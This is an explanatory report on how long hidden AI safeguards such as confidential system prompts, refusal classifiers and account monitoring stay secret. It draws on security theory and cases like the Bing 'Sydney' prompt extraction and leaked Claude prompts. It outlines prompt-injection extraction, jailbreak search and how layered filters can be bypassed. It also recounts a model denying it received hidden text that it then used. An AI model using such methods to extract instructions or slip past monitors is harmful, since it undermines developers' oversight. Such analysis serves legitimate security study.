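# How quickly hidden AI safeguards are uncovered

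## What developers hide and what counts as uncovering it

Companies limit what their AI chatbots will do and keep some of those limits secret. A *hidden safeguard* is a protection whose existence, content or operation the developer does not show to users. It may be a set of private instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation, or a filter that stops certain requests without explanation. Some stay secret for only days, as the confidential "Sydney" instructions for Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in February 2023. This report examines how long such details stay secret once the public can use a system, and whether it matters when they come out, since a safeguard may keep working after its details leak or fail while they are still secret.

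### The path of one request

Developers can put safety rules in a *system prompt*, a block of instructions that the model reads before the user's question and that the user normally does not see. Much of the prompt concerns tone and product facts. Before the AI developer Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its reviewers found the underlying model too ready to give specific guidance on using illegal drugs. The company reworded the default system prompt to set a clearer limit, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards.

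The model also has its own tendency to refuse, which it learns in training when the developer rewards it for declining some kinds of request. This tendency is spread across billions of numerical settings, so the model contains no written rule that someone could copy out. The developer can hide the policy behind the training and the boundary between requests the model accepts and those it refuses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with an adjustable boundary, so that the model refuses more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. Mapping the boundary from one account therefore doesn't show where it falls for every account.

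*Classifiers* are separate, usually smaller AI models that label requests to the main model, or its answers, as allowed or blocked. Fable 5 uses two stages of them for cybersecurity. The first is a probe, a detector that takes little compute and works on the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The probe screens all traffic, a second language model checks whatever it flags, and the two results together determine whether to block. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower "safety reasoner" sorts the answer into a list of threats and blocks it if it ranks as high risk. For some riskier uses, a further detector can pause an answer partway through while another check runs. If it was a false alarm, the pause may look to the user like a slow connection.

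Anthropic's classifiers also check files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

A system can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, and the developer chooses whether to tell the user. In Anthropic's apps, a request that tripped Fable 5's cyber filter at launch went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice naming the model that answered. For requests for help in building frontier AI models, Anthropic at first chose not to tell users. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 itself would still answer these requests, but less well. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the methods Anthropic named, including altering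 the user's prompt and "steering vectors", which are adjustments to the model's internal computations. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic disclosed the limit in the system card on the first day but hid when it was operating, so nobody could tell whether it had affected a particular answer. The company stopped hiding this within two days of launch. Model substitutions are hard to spot from outside in any case. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that even professional testers could not readily tell whether they had the full model or a lesser one.

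The last layer operates after the conversation. At OpenAI, accounts that reach certain risk thresholds get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company may then add monitoring, move the account to stricter blocking, or suspend it. This is probably the hardest layer to study from outside, because researchers can observe nothing until the account is penalized, and an experimenter who triggers a penalty may lose the account needed for the next experiment.

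### Why several imperfect layers

Developers stack these protections because none of them works every time, an approach that security engineers call *defence in depth*. Three layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a thousand, provided that their misses are unrelated. But the second and third layers add no protection against a disguise that fools all three.

Developers therefore try to make the layers fail differently, which is why OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's internal probe and external classifier each caught things the other missed. A classifier that examined question and answer together cut successful attacks by more than half compared with separate checks on each, but it used 50% more compute. Running a lightweight probe first, and the classifier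 only on traffic the probe flagged, reduced the overhead to roughly 1%. The probe could be set to flag traffic readily because a false alarm led to a second check rather than a refusal.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company deliberately sets the classifier to block requests that are probably harmless. This causes more *false positives*, harmless requests that the safeguard blocks, but it also means that a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards, may reach only material of little danger. A *universal jailbreak* is more serious because it works across a whole class of harmful requests. A headline that someone has "broken" a safeguard can refer to either kind of jailbreak.

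### Why developers hide them

The reason developers give most readily for hiding details of their safeguards is that the details would help attackers. OpenAI says its published account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report, which it withholds partly because the report contains "information potentially useful to attackers". It has some evidence that such information helps. Its own *red-teamers*, people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, could see the internal safeguard policies and the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI writes that this made jailbreaks easier to discover. The four outside firms it hired learned which stage had blocked each attempt, which let them search more systematically than an ordinary customer could. They still found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

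WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026) notes that safeguards users can see may be easier to probe. A visible notice tells an attacker whether each attempt triggered the safeguard, whereas a quietly weakened answer leaves the attacker unsure. Hidden weakening also leaves honest users unsure, and researchers objected that it could distort their evaluations of the model.

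In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), New York University computer scientists Hall, Mundahl and Park accept that hiding a well-built system can make its flaws harder to find, since an attacker must first work out how it operates. But they object to secrecy as the main protection, calling it risky at best and a source of false confidence at worst. They also list other reasons opponents of transparency give, including trade secrets. Protecting commercial know-how is a plausible motive for hiding AI safeguards, since a carefully written system prompt can be copied in seconds and a classifier reflects costly decisions about training data.

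Embarrassment is harder to document as a motive, because companies are unlikely to give it as a reason. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why laboratories might withhold safety work, lists reputation as a possible incentive. Disclosure can draw public criticism, as it did with Fable 5. Critics called the silent limit "secret sabotage" within a day of its release, and Anthropic apologised.

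Developers may also hide safeguards to keep the freedom to change them. OpenAI states that its thresholds for acting against accounts differ between products and will keep evolving. A company that has never published a threshold can change it without explaining why. This motive seems weaker than the others, though, because a company can also change rules it has published. Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block and allow, and warned that the classifiers might change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company also moved the boundary of its biology filter after launch so that far fewer harmless questions triggered it.

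### Detection, recovery and bypass

"Uncovering" a safeguard can mean three things. *Detection* is learning that a hidden safeguard exists. *Recovery* is learning its contents or how it works. *Bypass* is obtaining what it was meant to block, with or without knowing how it works.

An invented example shows how bypass, detection and recovery can happen months apart. A company launches a homework helper on 1 September with an undisclosed classifier that spots requests for complete school essays and sends them to a weaker model, which returns only an outline. On 4 September a student who doesn't know about the classifier bypasses it by asking for a long letter to an aunt about the causes of the First World War. The student gets a full essay and hands it in. Detection comes on 20 September, when two teachers compare notes and realise that essay questions get oddly poor answers. Recovery comes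 in January, when a researcher finishes sending the helper several thousand varied requests and can predict nearly every time which ones it will divert.

The secret lasted three days, nineteen days or four months, depending on what counts as uncovering it. Reporting only one of these figures can make the same filter look hopeless or impressive. If the company retrains the classifier in February, the researcher's findings will start to go out of date, and the student's trick may or may not still work.

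The homework filter was well hidden but weak. A safeguard can also be strong but poorly hidden, because strength and secrecy are separate properties. Hall and colleagues write that a vulnerability is the flaw in the system, which exists whether or not anyone has described it. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows its design.

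Anthropic's filters come fairly close to a strong public safeguard. The company published the two-stage design of its Constitutional Classifiers, including the kinds of attack that had beaten the previous version. It reported that 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts had found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Those tests came before publication, so they cannot show whether the filter holds up against attackers who have read the design. Anthropic then based Fable 5's cyber filter on the same approach. In a public competition against a near-copy of that filter, contestants had found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one by 5 June 2026, after about 100,000 attempts. Attackers who know the design still cannot practise against the filter in private, because they don't have the trained classifier. If a developer published the classifier too, the filter would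 face a much harder test.

Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them, so recovering Claude's system prompt uncovers very little.

### Measures of time and effort

Evidence on how long safeguards last comes in four units with no fixed conversion rate between them: calendar time since release, hours of expert effort, number of queries, and money.

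Calendar time is the easiest measure to establish, but it depends heavily on how many people are trying. If 10,000 users each spend six minutes probing a new chatbot on its first day, they put in a total of 1,000 hours. A lone specialist working full time would need about half a year to do the same. People may therefore spend more effort on a secret uncovered within a day than on one that lasts for months in a product hardly anyone attacks.

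Counting hours of expert effort adjusts for the number of people attacking a safeguard, but not for their skill, tools or access. Anthropic said it expected Fable 5's classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but that estimate concerns a few very capable people and is little guide to how long amateurs would take. Even one team's hours on different safeguards can be hard to compare. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, cautioned that its time on Fable 5 did not measure relative robustness and was not directly comparable with its tests of other safeguards, partly because its staff had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

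The effort behind a query depends on how the attacker works, so query counts are less objective than they seem. Anthropic estimated that the 100,000 attempts in its public competition took on the order of 1,000 hours, or 100 an hour, and its earlier red-teaming works out at about 116 an hour. Both rates reflect people working through conversations by hand. Contestants in the competition had no programming interface to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. A script with neither restriction could send the same number of queries far faster, and many of them might be near-duplicates from which the attacker learns nothing.

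A cost in money can in principle include salaries, computing and access fees, but published figures are usually incomplete. OpenAI put one portion of its automated red-teaming of Astra at 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip), excluding the computing used by the attacking models. Developers can also change what an attack costs without changing the strength of the filter. Anthropic, for example, charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, with the stated aim of disrupting coordinated attacks.

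## What security theory predicts about the life of a secret

Cryptographers were debating which secrets a defender can rely on long before chatbots had hidden instructions. Kerckhoffs published a survey of military ciphers in 1883, and *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists the six requirements he set. The one now called Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher must remain secure even if its design is stolen.

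### Secret designs and secret keys

The users of a cipher still share one secret, the key. The law professor Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a cipher that turns letters into numbers. Its design is the rule that the numbers follow alphabetical order, and its key is the number that stands for A. Only 26 keys are possible, so an enemy who learns the design can quickly try them all. Modern ciphers have public designs, but a typical key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

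A key is also easy to replace. If a thief steals it, the users can pick another random number that works just as well, and the thief has to start again. Petitcolas concludes that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and its owners should be able to replace them easily. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put the principle as "the enemy knows the system". Under this principle, designers should plan as if the enemy already knew the design, though they don't have to publish it. The opposite policy, relying on attackers' ignorance of how a protection works, is called *security through obscurity*.

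Most hidden AI safeguards contain nothing that works like a key. A system prompt comes closest, since a developer can rewrite it in minutes. But the wording of a prompt is what makes it useful, so the new version must contain much the same rules, and whoever extracted the old one can probably extract the new one the same way. A classifier fits the comparison even less well. Its mistakes come from its training data and training method, and a developer can't remove them by changing one number. After an attacker finds a blind spot, the developer has to train the classifier again, and the new one may share the blind spot. (The secret keys behind some watermarks, statistical marks hidden in AI-generated text, are an exception.)

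### Hiding flaws and repairing them

Kerckhoffs's principle is advice on how to build a system, while Bellovin and Bush (2002) were more concerned with what happens after someone finds a flaw in one. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, they argued that hiding a flaw makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely because attackers share information faster than defenders. Some hackers gain status by revealing security holes, so the news spreads fast among them. Security professionals who keep quiet prevent their colleagues from working on a fix.

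Their example is a weakness in the Domain Name System, the internet's address book. Attackers knew about it long before most defenders did, and Bellovin and Bush think that keeping it quiet probably delayed cryptographic protection for the system. They still accept the custom of giving the manufacturer a short warning before publication so that it can prepare and test a repair.

Records of real attacks partly support this argument. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detectors at 960 firms to compare immediate publication of software flaws with publication after a private warning. When flaws were published immediately, attacks started and ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a journal article that appears to cover the same research, also reports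 that immediate publication raised the risk of a first attack. Both policies ended in publication, so the comparison can't show what happens when a company never tells anyone about a flaw.

Hall and colleagues think outsiders could do the same repair work for AI if developers let them. They point to NIST, the American standards agency, which chooses ciphers through public competitions that require every entrant to publish a full description. They also note that experts had long doubted that removing names from personal records was enough to anonymise them, but companies took the risk seriously only after researchers identified individuals in data released by firms such as AOL and Netflix. Many AI developers' terms of service still forbid or discourage similar probing of their models.

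Hall and colleagues also explain where the comparison with ordinary software fails. An engineer can usually publish a program without the private data it handles, whereas a trained model depends on its training data and may leak it. People also game any measure once they know that decisions depend on it. If a developer published exactly how its classifier scores requests, users could word their requests to get the score they want, a problem for which Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research. They mention a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security, because flaws in both are hard to fix. If so, Bellovin and Bush's case is weaker, because it depends on defenders being able to use what they learn. A software company can often fix a flaw with a few lines of code, but retraining a filter against one jailbreak may not stop similar ones.

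### Three factors that wear a secret out

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) tries to explain when the military slogan "loose lips sink ships" is right and when the programmers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" is right, by comparing how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Publishing a map of a minefield mainly helps the enemy. Disclosing a flaw in widely used software can help defenders a great deal, because many users need the fix and the company can't reach them all privately.

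In the 2001 draft, Swire imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to his house. The pit works well against the first trespasser but badly against the next if the first got out or had time to shout. How soon it becomes useless depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how freely they share what they learn.

People can probe a public chatbot easily and often. When Swire was writing, the US military reported more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers, and he thought a hidden trap was unlikely to work against attackers that persistent. He also imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them rigged to freeze it for good. An intruder with one copy would probably freeze it, but one with a dozen copies could try every way in.

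The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004), replying to Swire on the Full Disclosure mailing list, thought this example still overstated how well the traps work. Researchers study a program on their own machines and can reset it whenever they like, so they never need a second copy. He granted that web applications are different, because they often run on someone else's computer. The same is true of a chatbot on a company's servers. Its attackers have only *black-box access*, meaning that they can send inputs and see outputs but can't inspect the system itself. The developer can therefore count their attempts, charge for them, suspend accounts or change the filter halfway through a search. Developers lose all of these advantages if they release the model for people to run on their own computers.

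What attackers learn varies more from one safeguard to another. Swire contrasts a pit, which everyone can see once somebody has fallen in, with a hidden camera, which may record a hundred burglars without any noticing. A refusal with a notice is like the pit, and silent monitoring of accounts is like the camera, at least until the developer acts on what the monitoring has recorded. The silently weakened answers that Fable 5 gave in its first days fall somewhere between the two.

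An attacker can also learn more from one request about a system prompt than about a classifier. A single reply from a chatbot can contain its whole system prompt. A classifier that only blocks or allows reveals at most one bit per request, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Working out what it blocks in general should therefore take a great many requests, although someone who wants one forbidden answer doesn't need to know that much.

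Developers may find it hard to judge how much attackers are learning. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack warned that a defender who underestimates this will make bad decisions, and imagined one saying "that’ll take them weeks to figure out". Swire agreed that attackers' learning is often hard to estimate. This is a serious gap in the model for anyone who wants a forecast in days, and it leaves the model better at ranking secrets than at predicting when they will be uncovered. Aitel complained more broadly that Swire's claims were untestable.

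Sharing an attack takes little effort, but Swire noticed that it doesn't always enable others to carry it out. He compared hackers with video game players, who post complete walkthroughs soon after a game comes out. Yet the security experts he interviewed told him that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, because many attackers follow a script and don't know what to do when a step fails. Anybody can read a leaked system prompt, but a jailbreak may need adapting to each request and may stop working after an update. Some people who find a bypass also keep quiet, because they profit from it or because the developer has paid them to report it privately. A bypass may therefore have been discovered long before the public hears of it.

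Defenders can slow this down by changing their safeguards unpredictably. What attackers learned earlier is then no longer useful, and every attack is again a first attack. Swire explains the power of a key in the same way. OpenAI's adjustable refusal boundary for GPT-6 Astra works a little like this. But frequent changes burden honest users, as mandatory password changes every 90 days do, and they help only if the weak spots change too.

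### What a million attempts can do

Suppose that one attempt in 100,000 gets past a filter. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. For 1,000 attempts this is about 1%, so a team that tested the filter 1,000 times would very probably find nothing. The chance rises to 63% for 100,000 attempts and 99.995% for a million. It reaches 50% at about 69,000 attempts, which would take about ten weeks at 1,000 attempts a day and less than 17 hours at 100,000 a day against the same filter.

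This calculation treats attempts as independent, so each has the same chance of success regardless of what happened in the others. But real attackers learn from their failures. If their odds doubled after every 1,000 failures, they would reach an even chance of success after about 6,100 attempts instead of 69,000. Real attackers also copy each other, so a million attempts may contain only a thousand different ideas. If the filter always responds to the same idea in the same way, the other 999,000 attempts don't raise the chance of success.

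The figure of one in 100,000 may itself be an average that reflects uncertainty about the filter. For example, there may be a 10% chance that the filter has a weakness that one attempt in 10,000 would hit, and a 90% chance that it has none. The average is still one in 100,000, but the overall chance of success can't exceed 10%, no matter how many attempts are made.

| Assumption | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts | Chance of a success in 1,000,000 attempts |
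|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | about 1% | 99.995% |
| Only 1,000 different ideas, endlessly repeated | about 1% | about 1% |
| A 10% chance that any weakness exists | about 1% | 10% |

A small test can't distinguish the three cases, because it gives nearly the same result in each. Even a large test can miss a low success rate. The public competition against a near-copy of Fable 5's cyber filter had produced no universal jailbreak after about 100,000 attempts. If those attempts had been independent, the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above roughly three in 100,000. A filter that attacks beat at just below that rate would almost certainly fail within a million similar attempts.

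### A measured benefit from hiding a defence

The theory so far suggests that secrecy isn't worth the effort, but some of the best evidence to the contrary comes from image recognition. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures what attackers gain from learning a single fact about a defence. It studies adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a model to misidentify them. The attacker can't practise on the target, so they prepare the image on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope that it will fool the target as well. The defender chooses whether to protect the target against such images, and the attacker chooses whether to use a protected surrogate.

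Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks across 181 models, using two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and ImageNet (a thousand). Attackers did better on average when their surrogate matched the defender's choice. The table gives the average percentage of images that they reported the target misclassified.

| Target | No attack | Unprotected surrogate | Protected surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
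| CIFAR-10, unprotected | 6.0 | 77.4 | 25.3 |
| CIFAR-10, protected | 12.3 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| ImageNet, unprotected | 24.2 | 57.4 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet, protected | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.3 |

Attackers would therefore like to know whether the target is protected. To measure the value of that knowledge, Fenaux and colleagues compared the attacker's results in two games. In the Nash game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. In the Stackelberg game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees that choice before responding. The difference in results is how much the attacker gains from seeing the defender's choice.

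One of the nine attacks, VNI-FGSM, shows how secrecy can help the defender. On ImageNet, if the defender openly protects the model, the attacker uses a protected surrogate and the model gets 36.41% of the images wrong. A defender who can hide the choice does slightly better by choosing at random, leaving the model unprotected about 22% of the time. The attacker then can't be sure of matching the defender's choice, and the average error with either surrogate is 36.07%, which is 0.34 percentage points lower. On CIFAR-10, secrecy doesn't help against the same attack, because protecting the model is the better choice whatever the attacker does.

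Secrecy helped the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image dataset, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the benefit fell to 0.18 points on ImageNet and disappeared on CIFAR-10.

These numbers are small, but they are for an attacker who reasons perfectly. If the attacker wrongly believes a protected CIFAR-10 model is unprotected, VNI-FGSM causes an error rate of 15.68% instead of 29.47%, an improvement of almost 14 percentage points for the defender. Researchers had been making the same mistake by testing such attacks only with unprotected surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that secrecy would help a defender more if there were several different defences to choose from. Their result is a counterexample to the view that hiding a defence adds nothing, because the defences were the same in both games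 and the defender still did better by keeping one yes-or-no fact secret.

A chatbot company may not be able to keep this benefit for long. The attacker in the study cannot practice on the target, whereas people can query a public chatbot all day. Fenaux and colleagues treat attacks that can query the target as Stackelberg games, in which the attacker responds to what the defender has done. They suggest limiting the rate of queries, which would slow attackers down. How much openness hurts the defender also depends on having to announce one fixed choice. In a game like this, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a defender can publish the odds of each choice without losing anything, provided that the actual draw stays secret. The odds then correspond to the public design in Kerckhoffs's arrangement, and the draw to the secret key.

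The experiments also bear on how easily a developer can replace an exposed filter. On CIFAR-10, images prepared to fool one unprotected model also fooled others most of the time, so separately trained models evidently share weaknesses. The effect was much weaker between protected models, and text filters may behave differently, but retraining a classifier is clearly a less effective way to recover from exposure than changing a key.

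### Predictions

If these arguments are right, the system prompts of popular chatbots should become public within days, and rewritten prompts about as quickly. Prompts in little-used products should stay secret longer but not survive many more extraction attempts. A prompt that stayed secret for months while thousands of people tried to extract it would be strong evidence against the theory.

Attackers should be able to bypass a classifier well before anyone can reconstruct it, because a bypass requires finding only one gap, while reconstruction requires mapping the whole decision boundary. People should work out a filter's rules sooner if it notifies them of each block than if it blocks silently. Account monitoring should stay hidden longest, and people should discover it more often through a leak or a visible penalty than through patient probing.

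Time to first bypass should shrink roughly in proportion to the number of different things people try. Timed tests by experts check this better than public releases do, because nobody knows how many attempts the public makes. A filter that resists a small team for weeks may still fail soon after release if the public tries new ideas. If it doesn't fail, the most likely explanations are that most of the public attempts were copies or that the filter has few weaknesses to find.

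A strong safeguard should last about as long whether or not its design is published. If bypasses multiply soon after a leak, much of the safeguard's protection came from secrecy. Bellovin and Bush's argument implies that developers will repair publicly reported flaws sooner than private ones, though for a learned filter the repair may block only the reported trick.

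## Cases from deployed systems: confidential system prompts

Microsoft's Bing Chat is an early test of the prediction that a popular chatbot's system prompt will become public within days. Microsoft announced the chatbot on 7 February 2023 and at first let only a limited group of testers use it. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reports that Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, got it to print its system prompt the next day by typing a request into the chat. Liu posted the text on 9 February.

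The prompt gave the chatbot the codename Sydney and forbade it to disclose that name. Sydney's answers had to be "informative, visual, logical, and actionable". It had to refuse requests for jokes that could hurt a group of people, for creative writing about politicians, and for text that would violate the copyright of books or songs. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* reported at least 30 further rules. Willison (2023) quoted the most relevant one, which required Sydney to refuse to reveal or change its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

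Liu used a known technique. The previous September, the data scientist Riley Goodside had shown that a user could get an earlier model, GPT-3, to ignore its instructions. Willison named this *prompt injection*, and the blogger Shawn Wang used it to expose the prompts of the Notion AI assistant. The one day it took to expose Bing's prompt is therefore the time it took someone to try a known method on a new product, which is easier than finding a new weakness.

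By Friday the original request no longer worked. Liu told Ars Technica that Microsoft had probably made only "a slight content filter tweak", then got the prompt again using a different method. The fix therefore lasted two days at most. On 14 February Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the text was genuine, and its director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, called the rules "part of an evolving list of controls".

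The leak revealed the whole system prompt, but it did not by itself bypass the prompt's rules. Someone who reads that Sydney must decline hurtful jokes still has to find a way to make Sydney tell one.

### Why system prompts are hard to hide

An ordinary program can use a secret without being able to print it. When a website checks a password, the code that does the checking never appears on the visitor's page. A language model has no such separation. The developer's server joins the system prompt to the user's message, and the model continues the combined text by predicting the next words. The model has to read the rules to follow them, so the developer can't encrypt them or store them out of the model's reach. The model's output, which can include those rules, goes to the user.

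A rule that the system prompt is confidential is itself part of the prompt. Training makes the model likely, but not certain, to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. Controlled experiments have measured how often attempts to extract the prompt succeed against various models.

Developers can also check the model's answers with a separate filter. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, prefers this to relying on the model itself. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns that training a model not to reveal its prompt does not guarantee that it never will. A filter can catch a word-for-word copy fairly easily. Paraphrases are much harder to catch, and a filter strict enough to catch them would probably also block replies to customers who reasonably ask what the chatbot is allowed to do.

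Even a perfect filter would not hide the model's behaviour. OWASP expects attackers to work out many of the rules by using the product and watching how it responds. Anthropic's official prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, includes a sample exchange in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model recognises the video-game character Sonic, declines, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison (2026) sent the same request and reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Fable 5.1 replied in almost the same words and drew the axolotl. If Anthropic had not published the example, a few users comparing their results might well have guessed that it existed.

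*Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), describes a test of hidden text in Claude's web app. Messages in the app carry a hidden tag that sets how hard the model should reason. A tester put a sentence about liking turtles inside the tag. Claude twice replied that it had received a blank message, but when the tester then asked it to guess a favourite animal, it answered "turtle". This is one anecdote about a harmless sentence, but it illustrates the difficulty, because the hidden text affected Claude's answer even though Claude had just denied receiving any.

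### Claude's prompts in 2026

By 2026 the time between a model's release and the publication of its system prompt had fallen from days to hours, at least for Anthropic's largest models. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted long prompts for three of them in a public collection on the code-sharing site GitHub.

According to 新智元's *仅一行代码，Fable 5复活了！* (2026), Pliny posted Fable 5's system prompt within 24 hours of the model's release on 9 June. The file had about 120,000 characters in 1,585 lines and included definitions of 18 tools, which are functions that let a model do things such as search the web or create a file. Anthropic's own published version, printed in English on its Russian-language documentation page *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), has only about 22,000 characters.

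Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). 新智元's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) reported that Pliny had posted more than 275,000 characters and 46 tools within hours. The article's timestamp supports this, because 9:45 a.m. on 2 September in Beijing was still the evening of 1 September in California. For Fable 5.2, 新智元 reported an interval of a little over two hours, but that article's timestamp cannot verify the claim because it was published on 13 November, days after the launch. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an official prompt dated 9 November, already lists Fable 5.2 among the company's public models.

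Part of Claude Opus 5's system prompt was available without extraction. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) reported the model's release on 24 July, and Willison (2026) was quoting from its official prompt by 9 August.

In the table, the lengths of the three extracted Fable prompts and the speed of their publication rest on 新智元's reports.

| System | Released | Text public | Length of that text | Confirmation |
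|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023 | 9 February 2023, by extraction | more than 30 rules | Microsoft, on 14 February 2023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | within 24 hours, by extraction | about 120,000 characters | partial: official version of about 22,000 characters |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | by 9 August 2026, official version | no published count | Anthropic's own text |
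| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | within hours, by extraction | more than 275,000 characters | partial: official version of about 27,000 characters |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by 9 November 2026 | about two hours after launch, by extraction | 953,659 characters | partial: official version of 31,881 characters |

Other developers' prompts have also become public, but with fewer recorded dates. OWASP's reference list includes a collection of ChatGPT prompts, a general archive of leaked prompts, and the prompt for OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* took its text from another archive, which more than 55,000 GitHub users had bookmarked. These archives are good evidence that people routinely extract prompts, but they provide little evidence of how quickly, since a prompt may have been in use for months before anyone tried to extract it.

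The Claude extraction times are also weaker evidence about secrecy than they seem. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent extraction, and one practised person, Pliny, did all three, so the times mostly reflect how soon Pliny tried. Bing Chat is the better test of a secret that its owner wanted to keep, because Microsoft had forbidden disclosure and blocked the first extraction method. Its prompt was still extracted within days, as the theory predicted, and so was the repaired version's.

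### The other 920,000 characters

Anthropic's official prompt for Fable 5.2 looks much shorter than the version Pliny posted. It has 31,881 characters in 178 lines, about 3.3% of the 953,659 characters in Pliny's 7,832-line version. 新智元 broke the longer text down as follows.

| Material in the extracted Fable 5.2 text | Characters, approximately | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on behaviour, memory and safety | 196,000 | 21% |
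| Definitions of 128 tools | 330,000 | 35% |
| Manuals for 44 skills | 428,000 | 45% |

So nearly four-fifths of it is closer to technical documentation than to a secret rulebook. The definition of a single tool, which displays small web applications, is 37,794 characters long, more than the whole official prompt. The skill manuals cover errands such as filing an expense claim, renewing a prescription or booking a table by phone. When Claude calls to book a table, it must first tell whoever answers that it is an AI assistant, and it should hang up and report back if it has waited in a queue for more than two or three minutes.

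The remaining 196,000 characters are still about six times the length of the official version, and they include safeguards. When Claude works on a user's own computer, commands that delete files fail by default. Claude must refuse to trade shares, transfer money or enter real passwords, even with the user's explicit permission. It may not store salaries, diagnoses or identity numbers in its long-term memory unless asked.

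According to 新智元, line 119 tells the model that Anthropic's training weakened its ability to optimise accelerator kernels, the low-level code that runs on AI chips. It reportedly also tells the model to trust its own judgement less on such tasks and consult outside documentation. 新智元 thought the real motive was to stop others from using Claude to speed up their own AI training. Developers often have to tell a model about safeguards outside the prompt. If the passage is accurate, an extracted prompt can therefore expose a safeguard that was trained into the model and that no user could have copied out of it.

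The comparison is seriously flawed, though, because by 新智元's own account Pliny took the long text from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the official prompt is for the Claude chat apps. Willison noted in September that Anthropic didn't publish prompts for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, its tool for office work. Some of the 920,000 characters may be missing from the official version only because they belong to another product. The apparent eightfold growth since June has the same problem if the earlier files came from the chat apps.

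The length is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic has said about Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic as saying that the Fable models "want a smaller system prompt". At roughly four characters per token, the unit in which models process text, Pliny's file would come to about 240,000 tokens. Nearly a quarter of the million tokens that Fable 5.2 can take in at once would then be filled before the user typed anything. A likely explanation is that the file gathers everything the model *can* receive, including manuals that it opens only when a task calls for them. In that case, both the 80% cut and the 953,659 characters could be correct, and "system prompt" would be a misleading name for the file.

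### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A chatbot with no prompt to recite can make up a convincing one. The Decoder warned at the time that all of the text Sydney recited might be invented or out of date. Liu had noticed that a date in it looked wrong, but also that the chatbot kept reciting similar text.

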